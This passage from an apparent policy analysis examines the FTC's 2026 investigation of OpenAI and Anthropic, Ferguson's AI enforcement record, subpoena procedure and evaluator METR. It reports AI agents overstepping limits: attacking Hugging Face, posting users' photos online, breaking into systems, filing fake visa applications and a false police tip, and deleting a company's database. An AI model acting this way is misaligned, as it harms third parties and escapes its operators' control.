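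In the statement, the Force expects companies to "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities". This applies to the FTC, whose investigation is civil law enforcement. A company that refused to hand over documents would therefore be defying the White House group on which Ferguson sits. Companies still have a right to object to a subpoena, so the statement would not decide a legal dispute over one. But a lab would find it more awkward to complain to the White House that the FTC was asking for too much.

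The statement may also give the FTC more material, because a lab that reports incidents quickly and publicly shows investigators what to ask about. The demand could lead companies to disclose less if they feared that every disclosure would end up in an FTC file, but they would then be hiding incidents from the White House as well.

### Whether policy changed or only its tone

On September 30, Basu summed up the Accord's terms in Axios as an instruction to "police yourselves". Fifteen days later, in an Axios report on the FTC's subpoenas, Curi wrote that the administration had taken "a more aggressive posture" and was showing "a firm hand". Both descriptions were reasonable when they appeared.

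The law changed very little between the two articles. The administration issued no regulation requiring labs to report incidents or test their models, and Congress passed no such law. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter in mid-October, but a charter gives it no power over private companies. The December meeting was a natural occasion to attach penalties to the October demand or make the Accord binding, but officials obtained only dates for promises that remain voluntary.

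The government was also more involved before October than the word "self-policing" implies. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that in May, Google, Microsoft, xAI and other companies agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate their most advanced models before release. The evaluations were voluntary and meant for national security, not consumer protection, but the administration's request for them suggests that it wanted some role in the safety of AI models.

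The FTC's subpoenas are the strongest evidence of real change, because a court can order a company to comply with a CID, while the Accord is only a promise. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI. But officials say it began in the summer, well before the Accord, so a change of attitude in October cannot have prompted it, though it may have made the demands easier to send.

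The administration's tone changed much more than its policy. In both phases, it opposed new rules for AI companies and said existing law still applied to them. Vance made the second point on the same day Trump praised self-regulation. The change reporters noticed in October was mostly that officials had started to act on that point, under pressure from a series of embarrassing incidents.

This gives the White House its own reason to let the investigation continue. Raw Story observes that the investigation is a useful talking point against people who want Congress to write a new regulatory framework for AI. The argument that existing law is enough depends on someone visibly enforcing that law, and it would be weaker if the FTC subpoenaed two leading labs and then quietly closed its files. But a quick settlement over misleading safety claims would support the argument about as well as a long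 lawsuit over how labs test their agents, with much less risk of losing.

### What the FTC may still do

None of these documents forbids the FTC from investigating an AI lab, suing one or negotiating a consent order. The Action Plan's review covers investigations from before Trump returned to office. The proposed policy statement would not bind anyone the way a statute does, and it affirms that Section 5 applies to AI companies.

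The administration's AI policies discourage some kinds of cases. Ferguson would have trouble defending a claim that a lab broke the law merely because it built a model that someone could misuse or that made mistakes. He would also contradict his own agency's proposal if he accused a company of deception for not changing its model's accurate answers as a state wanted. A case that set general technical standards for the whole industry would clash with the administration's preference for light national rules, even if a court would hear it.

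The FTC can still investigate most of the subjects of the October subpoenas. Nothing in the administration's published policy protects a company that exaggerated its safety measures, broke its privacy promises or let its agents post customers' photos on other websites. But the policy gives the FTC much less support for imposing a demanding remedy, because the Action Plan treats burdensome orders, like burdensome investigations, as a problem.

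## What Ferguson has said and done about AI

The administration's AI policy leaves FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson a lot of room to choose what kind of case to bring, so his own views matter. He joined the FTC in April 2024, as a Republican in the minority, and has written and spoken about AI regularly since. MLex (2026) wrote in a profile that Ferguson, joined by fellow commissioner Mark Meador, "really is the FTC."

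For most of that time, Ferguson wanted to punish AI companies for lying about their products, but not for building something a customer might misuse. The 2026 break-ins were harder to fit into that position because the companies themselves were running the AI that did the damage.

### The Rytr case

On September 25, 2024, the Commission, then under Democratic control, announced a case against Rytr, which sold a package of more than 40 AI writing tools, including one that wrote customer reviews. A user typed in a product name or some keywords, and the tool produced a review full of specific details the user had never supplied. Subscribers could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month.

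The FTC majority's case against Rytr relied mainly on a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", which goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that sold retailers clothing falsely labeled as wool. The retailers knew the labels were false, but the company was still liable because it had given them the means to cheat their customers. The majority argued that Rytr had similarly given businesses the means to publish fake reviews, though the FTC did not accuse Rytr itself of lying to anyone. The majority also argued that offering the tool was unfair. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering it.

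Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the complaint against Rytr did not identify any published review written with its tool, let alone a false one. Courts had mostly applied the doctrine to products that were deceptive in themselves and to false marketing material that sellers passed on to consumers. Rytr's tool could also help an honest customer write a first draft. By the majority's reasoning, he wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would be breaking the law too.

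Ferguson would hold a toolmaker responsible if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use its product to break the law. He might also have supported the case if the tool had no real legitimate use.

Ferguson also argued more broadly in the dissent that neither AI's critics nor its promoters really understood its potential, and he called that ignorance "a reason to stay our hand." He wrote that "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI." He had no objection if the FTC's ordinary work against fraud caught some AI companies.

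Ferguson let his Republican colleague Melissa Holyoak address the unfairness claim and joined her dissent. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she warned the FTC against using settlements to advance claims that a court would be very unlikely to accept. That warning could now constrain Ferguson. Even if a lab agreed to an ambitious consent order just to end the investigation, he would have trouble defending the order if its legal theory were as weak as the one he rejected in 2024.

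The outgoing majority made the Rytr settlement final in December 2024. A year later, on December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Meador voted 2–0 to cancel it, with Rytr's consent, as part of the review of old orders that the AI Action Plan had called for. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* closely follows Ferguson's dissent. Some Rytr users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew these users were deceiving anyone with them. The two commissioners also found that the complaint's unfairness claim had not adequately alleged any injury to consumers.

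Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the FTC's announcement that the law does not allow it to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner." The FTC also sent companies a letter about its rule against fake reviews. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) presents the two steps as a shift from the makers of such tools to the people who publish fake reviews.

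This reasoning would help OpenAI if a criminal used ChatGPT to write scam emails. It would help much less with the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

### The AI cases he has supported

The FTC announced five AI cases on the day it announced Rytr, and Ferguson opposed only that one. In a footnote to his dissent, he specifically endorsed the case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a robot lawyer. He has since supported several similar cases, first as a commissioner and then as chairman:

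| Company | Claim the FTC called false or unsupported | Main terms of the order |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (2024) | Its chatbot could do the work of a human lawyer | Pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, stop making such claims without evidence |
| Evolv (2024) | Its AI scanners could reliably detect weapons while ignoring harmless items | Stop making unsupported claims, let some schools cancel their contracts |
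| IntelliVision (2024) | Its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias | Stop misrepresenting the software's accuracy or bias |
| Workado (2025) | Its tool could identify AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Stop making accuracy claims without evidence, notify customers |

In the Workado case, the FTC cited tests in which the tool was 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. In August 2025, the agency also sued Air AI, which sold software it said could replace human sales staff. The FTC alleged that Air AI had misled small businesses about how much they would earn, and that some had lost as much as $250,000.

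*Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Casper, 2026) reports that Ferguson still described his AI work this way in August 2026. He told a conference in Aspen that the FTC was going after companies whose marketing promised more than their products delivered, and that it had abandoned the previous administration's practice of targeting products for a "potentially illegal" use.

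These cases are a limited guide to how Ferguson would treat OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies were far smaller, the remedies were mild, and most of the claims were easy to check. A claim that a tool spots AI-written text 98% of the time is easier to check than a lab's much vaguer statement that it tests its models carefully. Evolv is the closest match, because it was publicly traded and the FTC challenged what it had told schools about safety.

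### Chatbots and children

Ferguson's record on chatbots and children is more mixed than his speeches suggest. In January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, the Democratic majority sent the Justice Department a complaint against Snap over alleged harm to young users of its My AI chatbot. Ferguson opposed it on constitutional grounds. In a second *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he accused the outgoing administration of ramming through an unpopular agenda in its final hours. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued Snap.

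In September 2025, as chairman, Ferguson opened the Section 6(b) study of companion chatbots from seven companies, including Snap. Parents had begun suing chatbot makers over their children's suicides. Lennett mentions the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents say ChatGPT gave him explicit instructions.

The FTC asked the companies how they test chatbots for harm before and after release, how they limit use by children, and what they tell parents about the risks. It also asked how they make money from keeping users engaged, design their chatbots' characters, and handle personal information from conversations. All three commissioners then in office voted for the study. In a separate statement, Meador wrote that the FTC should not hesitate to act if later investigations found violations.

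In the FTC's announcement of its chatbot study, Ferguson called protecting children online "a top priority for the Trump-Vance FTC" and mentioned innovation in the same sentence. Platformer's *Are Republicans changing their minds about AI safety?* described this as an attempt to straddle the administration's conflicting positions and noted that he did not say what would happen if the two aims clashed. In Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*, Ashley Gold called the study a "rare rebuke" from the Trump administration but expected little to change unless the FTC went after specific conduct.

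On June 23, 2026, nine months later, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) described the study's report as still forthcoming, and it does not appear to have come out since. Ferguson told Miller and Swift that it could give lawmakers better evidence than anecdotes and that the findings would inform the FTC's enforcement, though he signaled a cautious approach at first. Children may be a priority for him, but more than a year after the study began, it has led to no publicly known case against any of the seven companies.

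### The role he wants for the FTC

Speaking about antitrust law in Seoul, FTC chairman Ferguson (2025) called himself a "cop on the beat" rather than a central planner who shapes markets through rules. He takes the same view of AI.

On April 15, 2026, Ferguson told a Senate committee that the FTC should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator", according to Hughes (2026), in *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*. But he asked Congress for a federal privacy law that the FTC would enforce. Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, reports that he also promised to use the agency's existing powers against deceptive AI claims and fraud that relies on AI. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), a legal summary of the hearing, also lists harm to children among his targets and quotes him calling the European Union's AI Act "a recipe for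 killing innovation."

A month earlier, Ferguson had warned that the US economy would be in "serious trouble" if the country fell behind in AI, MLex reported. He would therefore probably think hard before seeking an order that slowed the release of new American models, though he could still sue a lab.

### The labs' request for an antitrust exemption

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and asked for an exemption from antitrust law. Without one, competitors that agreed to delay their products for safety could still be breaking the law. Amodei warned that within as little as six months, AI agents could be capable of shutting down the internet.

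Ferguson responded about a week later at Georgetown University. When companies come to Washington asking for both regulations and an antitrust exemption, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off." *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he accused them of seeking "barriers to entry" that would protect them from challengers. He did not name Anthropic.

His argument, an old one in economics, is that costly safety rules can protect the companies that already lead the market, because a large lab can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing, while a new competitor may not be able to. An agreement among those companies on how fast to develop new models would also weaken competition between model developers, which Ferguson had called "pretty ferocious" in Aspen a month earlier.

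None of this shows that Amodei was insincere. A lab can benefit from a rule and still believe that the public needs it, and a slowdown would also reduce Anthropic's sales. Ferguson offered no evidence about the labs' motives beyond the combination of requests. But the suspicion spread within the administration. On October 7, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the labs had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The "moat" refers to the barriers to entry that Ferguson described.

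### Who answers for a rogue agent

Ferguson distrusts the labs' warnings, but ten days after Georgetown he argued that the labs should answer for what their agents do.

Ferguson spoke at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", meaning talk of AI agents as if they were people who had misbehaved. He said that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails (records of what the system did) later showed that it had followed instructions.

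That last claim is too simple. It fits Anthropic's break-ins fairly well, because Claude was carrying out tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. It fits OpenAI's case less well, since nobody has reported that OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Brinsa describes another case that complicates the claim. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, in about nine seconds. The agent broke PocketOS's written safety rules, but PocketOS had also left an access key where the agent could find it. Brinsa argues that responsibility should fall on the people who grant such access.

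Ferguson's legal point, that an AI agent is only a tool, does not depend on the audit trails. In his Rytr dissent, he refused to blame a toolmaker for what an independent customer might do. If the law treated an AI agent as an independent actor, a lab could similarly argue that the agent, not the company, had attacked Hugging Face. But if the agent is only a tool, the lab is the one using it. His Austin remarks are therefore consistent with the dissent, though they sound much tougher on AI companies.

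They are also consistent with what he said at Georgetown. He can believe that the labs exaggerate the dangers of AI to win favorable rules and still want them to pay for harm they cause. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson told the Austin audience it was too early for new laws. He said that if existing law proved inadequate, the government should not listen only to the leading companies about how to regulate them.

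Since the FTC cannot license models, this approach can only make a company pay after an unsafe release. That might deter a company from releasing a product it knows is dangerous, but it would do little about dangers nobody there foresaw.

Ferguson's most concrete suggestion in Austin was that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. That could matter for the ChatGPT users whose images OpenAI's agents posted on outside websites, if OpenAI waited too long to tell them.

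Zweifel-Keegan thinks that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates "a de facto federal standard" and that companies will need detailed records of what their agents were told and allowed to do. Brinsa is more cautious, noting that no rule, statute or court decision backs the remarks. Brinsa is right about the law, but a company under investigation would be unwise to ignore what the chairman says he will look for.

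### Whether he follows the president

Ferguson's critics think his priorities come from the White House, and their best evidence is his proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. In his Rytr dissent, he warned that punishing the maker of a writing tool would endanger free speech. Less than two years later, he proposed policing secret ideological steering in chatbots' answers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the proposal went beyond the FTC's earlier focus on false claims about what AI can do.

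Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026) calls the proposal an unconstitutional abuse of the FTC's authority. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) also describes it as politics presented as consumer protection, and Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI 'Ideological Bias' Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026) reports similar complaints from other opponents. Ferguson's inquiry into Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, has drawn similar criticism.

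The president's December 2025 order explains why the FTC chose ideology as the subject for a major statement on AI. Ferguson could reply that secret steering deceives customers whatever its politics, but that doesn't explain the choice of subject.

The critics' explanation accounts less well for the rest of Ferguson's record. He wrote the Rytr dissent while Joe Biden was president. At Georgetown, he said that he was giving his personal opinion and that Trump would set AI policy, but Godoy reports that his comments were the first public sign of how the administration viewed Amodei's proposal.

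Ferguson and Trump have mostly agreed on AI, so it is hard to tell how independent Ferguson is. He has never publicly pursued an AI case that the president was known to oppose.

### Which cases against the labs would suit him

A case about false safety claims would suit Ferguson best. If the FTC found that OpenAI had told customers its agents were securely contained while its engineers were warning that they weren't, he could bring the case without contradicting anything he has said since 2024. He would also be comfortable with a case about broken privacy promises.

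Ferguson would probably also like a case about children if it involved specific harm or false assurances to parents. His opposition to the Snap complaint suggests that he would want more than evidence that a chatbot was risky for young people. Such a case would be more likely to involve OpenAI than Anthropic, which was not part of the chatbot study.

Ferguson would surely be interested if the labs agreed to slow down without an antitrust exemption. But that would be a competition case, and officials have described the current investigation as a consumer protection one. The labs have also been asking for permission openly, which companies forming a cartel don't usually do.

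Ferguson would be reluctant to bring a case that blamed Anthropic for hackers' misuse of Claude, unless Anthropic knew what the hackers were doing and kept serving them. He would also resist using a settlement to create safety duties for the whole industry, since he has said only Congress can give the FTC that role.

Ferguson's response to careless testing is the hardest to predict. In Austin he sounded ready to hold a lab responsible for its own agents, but the AI cases he has backed so far have mostly been about what companies said, and a lab can test carelessly without saying anything false.

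## How the FTC compels documents and testimony

To gather evidence for a case, FTC lawyers can send companies and individuals civil investigative demands (CIDs). A recipient who ignores one usually faces no penalty until a federal judge has ordered compliance. The FTC rarely has to go to court, because recipients know that judges usually side with the agency.

The FTC can probably demand records from some organizations it probably can't sue, such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) describes METR as a research group based in Berkeley, California. As of early December, nobody had publicly confirmed that METR had received a demand.

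### Authorizing and serving a demand

The FTC compels documents and testimony under the FTC Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, and under its own rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023). Those rules allow the FTC to open an investigation at the president's request, though nobody has reported that Trump asked for this one.

The Commission's 2023 resolution authorizing civil investigative demands on AI products may already cover METR's records. But a commissioner, who is a political appointee, would still have to sign even a routine demand, because the Commission cannot delegate that signature to staff.

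The law lets the FTC send demands to any "person" who may hold relevant material. It defines a person to include any legal entity, so nonprofits like METR are not exempt. The FTC can demand physical objects as well as documents and testimony.

The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law it may have violated. It must also describe the documents clearly enough for METR to find them and give it a reasonable time to collect them. But the FTC can explain the investigation's purpose just by providing a copy of the Commission's resolution, so METR might not learn which of a lab's statements the FTC doubts.

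### Negotiating with staff

METR would have to meet with FTC staff, in person or by phone, within 14 days of receiving the demand, unless staff gave it more time. It would have to bring people who know its records. If the FTC had asked for everything METR collected while helping OpenAI investigate the attack on Hugging Face, METR could offer its analysis and a sample of the agents' transcripts first, and staff could postpone the rest.

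Senior officials in the FTC's consumer protection bureau can narrow a demand or extend its deadline without asking the commissioners. They could therefore let a lab hand over much less than a 50-page demand originally required, and the public would probably never know. But investigators can also use this flexibility to get the most important files quickly by dropping less important requests.

### Petitions to quash

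If the talks failed, METR could file a petition to quash, which asks the commissioners to cancel or narrow the demand. The petition would be due within 20 days after the FTC served the demand or by the demand's own deadline, whichever came first, though staff can grant extensions. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the commissioners consider only objections that the recipient has already raised with staff. METR could withhold the disputed material until the commissioners ruled, but would still have to provide everything else.

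The commissioners have 40 days to rule. Federal Register (2012) lists tighter deadlines for these rulings among the changes the FTC proposed to modernize its procedures.

A petition to quash a civil investigative demand (CID) is unlikely to succeed because it goes to the same commissioners who oversee the investigation. On January 15, 2026, the FTC issued CIDs to three medical nonprofits about their statements on treatments for minors with gender dysphoria. The Endocrine Society argued in its *Petition to Quash or Limit Civil Investigative Demand* that the CID exceeded the FTC's authority, violated the society's constitutional rights and was too broad and burdensome. On February 9, Lowell (2026) filed a similar petition as a lawyer for the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH).

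In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson rejected the Endocrine Society's petition on behalf of the two-member Commission. He also rejected petitions from WPATH and the American Academy of Pediatrics. Law360 reported the rejections on March 24, about six weeks after WPATH filed (*Endocrine Society v. Federal Trade Commission et al*).

Petitions also become public, except for confidential passages. The Endocrine Society attached the FTC's demand to its petition, so anyone can read what the agency asked for. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors in late October, and its lawyers may have thought publishing 50 pages of the FTC's questions would do more damage than answering them.

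If the FTC served its October 14 demands the same day, the labs had until November 3 to file petitions, unless staff gave them longer. No petition appears to have become public by early December, so both labs are probably negotiating.

### What a judge would ask

If METR still refused to comply, the FTC could ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. The court's test comes largely from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a Supreme Court case about reports the FTC had demanded from salt producers. The agency needs a lawful purpose, the information must be reasonably relevant to that purpose, and the demand can't be too vague or unduly burdensome.

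Recipients usually lose because none of these questions requires the FTC to show that anyone broke the law. The Court wrote in *Morton Salt* that an agency can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is violating the law. METR could therefore have to hand over its evidence even if that evidence strongly indicated that OpenAI had done nothing wrong.

A political motive does not necessarily make a subpoena's purpose unlawful. ABC News' *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused in August to treat Trump's goal of ending gender-affirming care as grounds for quashing a subpoena. A claim of retaliation for protected speech is a better defense, and in May it helped the Endocrine Society persuade a judge in Washington.

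Judges measure relevance against the Commission's resolution. The federal appeals court in Washington accepts the FTC's own view of what is relevant unless it is "obviously wrong." The resolution on AI products is so broad that a lab would struggle to argue that its safety records or advertising were irrelevant.

The D.C. Circuit ruled in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) that a recipient who objects to a demand as too burdensome must show that complying would seriously hinder its normal operations. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to show this because they can afford many lawyers. METR is much smaller, so it has a better argument, but a judge would be more likely to give it extra time or narrow the demand than to cancel it.

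Recipients normally have to wait for the FTC to go to court, because judges tend to dismiss earlier challenges as premature. The medical nonprofits relied on constitutional claims to try to avoid that wait. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission*, the academy sued on February 17, about five weeks before the Commission's ruling. It alleged retaliation and an unreasonable search, and argued that the FTC had no authority over its noncommercial speech. A lab could try the same approach, but a demand for its advertising would look much more like ordinary consumer protection.

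If METR lost and still refused, the judge could hold it in contempt, which usually means fines that grow until the recipient complies.

### How long it takes and who has to approve

| Step | Who acts for the FTC | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizing CIDs on a subject | Commissioners, by vote | A resolution can last for years |
| Signing a CID | One commissioner | No fixed time |
| Meeting with the recipient | Staff | Within 14 days of receipt, with extensions of up to 30 days |
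| Narrowing a CID or extending its deadline | Senior staff | During negotiations |
| Ruling on a petition to quash | Commissioners, by vote | Within 40 days of filing |
| Asking a court to enforce a CID | General counsel | After the recipient misses its deadline; a ruling often takes months |

The FTC's general counsel can go to court without a vote by the commissioners, so the agency doesn't need new political approval to pursue a recipient who refuses to comply with a demand. But the general counsel works under the chairman, and the FTC also wouldn't need a vote to let a missed deadline pass.

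A company can delay the FTC for years by fighting a subpoena in court. The drugmaker Boehringer Ingelheim fought one from 2009 to 2018, mostly over documents it said were privileged. But long court fights are rare, and collecting and reading the documents usually takes more of an investigation's time.

The FTC's investigation of Amazon Prime, which began in March 2021, may be a better guide for the labs. Amazon complained that demands for testimony from its founder, Jeff Bezos, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, were harassment, but the Commission ordered both men to testify in September 2022 and sued Amazon nine months later.

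At the same pace, an investigation that began in the summer of 2026 would lead to a lawsuit in the fall of 2028, a few months before Trump's term ends. His successor's FTC would then have to take the case to trial or settle it. If Ferguson wants to get a result himself, he has a reason to choose a narrow case he can finish quickly.

Under FTC rules, a recipient no longer has to preserve documents for an investigation if the FTC quietly drops it and staff send the recipient nothing in writing for 12 months. Private lawsuits might still require OpenAI to keep the same files.

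### Testimony under oath

The FTC can demand testimony from a named person or from an organization. An organization chooses its own witnesses, which can let a company avoid having its chief executive testify. Those witnesses must testify about all information reasonably available to the organization on the listed topics, and their answers bind it. The October 26 demands appear to be aimed at individuals, based on what the FTC's spokesperson told Curi.

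The hearing is private, and a stenographer records it. A witness can bring a lawyer, who can give confidential advice about any question. But the witness can refuse to answer only by invoking a legal right or privilege, such as the right against self-incrimination. To compel answers from someone who invokes that right, FTC lawyers need the attorney general's approval to grant immunity. That is another decision for a Trump appointee, and it could matter if an executive feared criminal charges over the break-ins.

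If METR had to testify about Anthropic's break-ins, Anthropic's lawyers could attend only if METR and the FTC official running the hearing both agreed. Without them there, Anthropic couldn't correct the testimony during the hearing, even if METR's staff described warnings or disagreements that never appeared in a published report.

### Trade secrets and privileged material

A lab can't withhold a document just because it contains trade secrets. It has to rely on the FTC to protect them. The agency puts a custodian in charge of the material. Federal law exempts the material from public records requests and bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets.

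The confidentiality protection has exceptions. The FTC can share the files with other federal and state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential, including state attorneys general who are already suing OpenAI. Congress can also ask for them. If the FTC sues, it can use the files as evidence, although a judge can seal sensitive parts.

Recipients can withhold privileged material, such as confidential legal advice, but they must give the FTC a detailed log of it. The log lists who wrote and received each document, its date, and the basis for claiming privilege. Investigators can use it to learn who was discussing an incident with lawyers, and when, even without seeing the documents' contents.

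A nondisclosure agreement between METR and a lab would not create a privilege. If a lab's lawyers had hired METR to help them give legal advice, the lab might be able to protect some of METR's notes and drafts, but it could not protect the underlying facts, such as which systems Claude entered.

### Whether the FTC could sue METR

Under Section 4 of the FTC Act, the agency can sue a corporation only if the corporation operates for its own profit, its members' profit, or similar private gain. This excludes most charities and research groups.

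The main precedent on the FTC's power over nonprofits is *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could sue the association, a nonprofit, because it provided substantial economic benefits to members who were in business for profit. It helped its dentists get insurance and financing, lobbied for them and marketed their services.

METR evaluates AI models and is not a trade association, so that precedent does little to help the FTC. Labs may benefit commercially from a favorable METR review, but they are its subjects and sometimes its clients, not its members. The FTC would need to show that METR was really operating for private profit, and nobody has reported evidence of that.

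Ferguson's FTC has been willing to test this limit. In June, the agency and four states sued WPATH, alleging that it had misled parents (Pineda, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission sues transgender medical nonprofit over pediatric statements*). Techdirt's *FTC Sues Transgender Health Nonprofit* (2026) calls the lawsuit baseless and clearly outside the agency's authority. But WPATH's members include doctors who charge for treatment, so the FTC can at least compare it to the dental association.

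METR could judge its own legal risk from the wording of any demand it received. In the Endocrine Society's case, the FTC was investigating whether the group had made false claims or "assisted others in making" them. A similar demand to METR might mean that the agency suspected it of helping a lab mislead customers. METR could object that the FTC had no jurisdiction over it, but judges usually don't settle that question until the agency brings a case. The objection would be even weaker if the demand concerned only the labs' conduct.

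### Whether labs will share less with evaluators

Labs could respond by telling METR less. Their lawyers might let evaluators read transcripts only on the lab's own computers, or route sensitive conversations through outside counsel. Evaluators who work inside the company might make them especially nervous, because they could testify about what they saw and heard there.

Anthropic has promised that kind of access. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes Dario Amodei's September pledge to give embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. SE Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic could withdraw the access at any time. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. If the access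 is that easy to withdraw, Anthropic might end it after a few uncomfortable subpoenas.

The strongest argument against exempting evaluators such as METR from FTC demands is that METR has evidence the agency needs. The FTC has few people who can judge how a lab tests and contains its agents, and METR has already looked into the most important incidents. An exemption would also give labs an obvious place to put embarrassing findings. Hiding information from METR would only partly protect a lab, because the FTC can demand the lab's own files.

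The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), when the IRS wanted an accounting firm's notes on a client. The firm argued that companies would be less candid with their auditors if the government could read such notes. The justices unanimously refused to create a privilege protecting them.

The comparison is imperfect because public companies are legally required to have audits, while labs can mostly choose whether to let METR in. METR may also find a subpoena useful, since legal compulsion could let it disclose information it had promised a lab to keep private. But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have come under political attack for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Evaluators may therefore see a demand as hostile even if the FTC only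 wants evidence.

There is no public sign yet that labs have cut back on what they share. They would gain little by replacing METR with the external auditors they agreed to hire by December 31, because the FTC could send those auditors the same demands.

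## Whether Anthropic is being singled out

Anthropic is on worse terms with the Trump administration than any other major American AI company. In February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. In October, Anthropic became the only company whose executives the FTC has publicly said it wants to question. These events could suggest that the agency is going after Anthropic for political reasons, but they don't prove it.

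There is plenty of evidence that the White House and the Pentagon are hostile to Anthropic, but much less that their hostility has affected what the FTC does. OpenAI, which has had no comparable fight with the administration, received a similar civil investigative demand on the same day. If the FTC were punishing Anthropic for its opinions, the company could invoke the First Amendment, which other organizations have used successfully against Ferguson's FTC.

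### The dispute with the Pentagon

The conflict began over how the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, could use Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on "any lawful use." Anthropic said the department had threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defense. It said the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

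Trump responded on Truth Social by calling Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordering agencies to drop its technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The department then applied the supply chain label, which Anthropic says the government had never used on an American company.

*U.S. says Anthropic is an 'unacceptable' national security risk* (Frenkel, 2026) reports that government lawyers defended the decision in a California court in March by arguing that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a war to suit its own interests. Anthropic argued in its complaint that the real reason was its public position on safety, and that the department had previously agreed to the same restrictions.

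Courts have disagreed about the government's treatment of Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court in California largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the supply chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. That decision did not overturn the district court's ruling, because the D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California.

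The conflict had also spread beyond the Pentagon. In June, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's technology. Fortune (2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, boasting that weekend that his department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever." *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Trump mocked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a "perfect little angel."

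But Amodei signed the White House Accord with Trump the same month. None of the earlier actions came from the FTC, and they matter to the investigation mainly because Trump can fire Ferguson, who knows what the president thinks of Anthropic.

### The accusation of fraud

On October 9, five days before the FTC sent its first CIDs, the Super Intelligence Force accused Anthropic of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems." Ferguson is a senior member of the Force.

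The accusation concerned incidents that Anthropic itself had reported. According to Curi and colleagues, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said the department had processed none of them and the model had not hacked any of its systems. Philadelphia police separately said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic published its own report that evening, and *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) covered it the next day.

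"Fraudulent" is a reasonable word for a visa application from someone who doesn't exist. But it also suggests that someone intended to deceive the government, and nobody has reported that anyone at Anthropic did. The Force could have described the same events as a testing failure.

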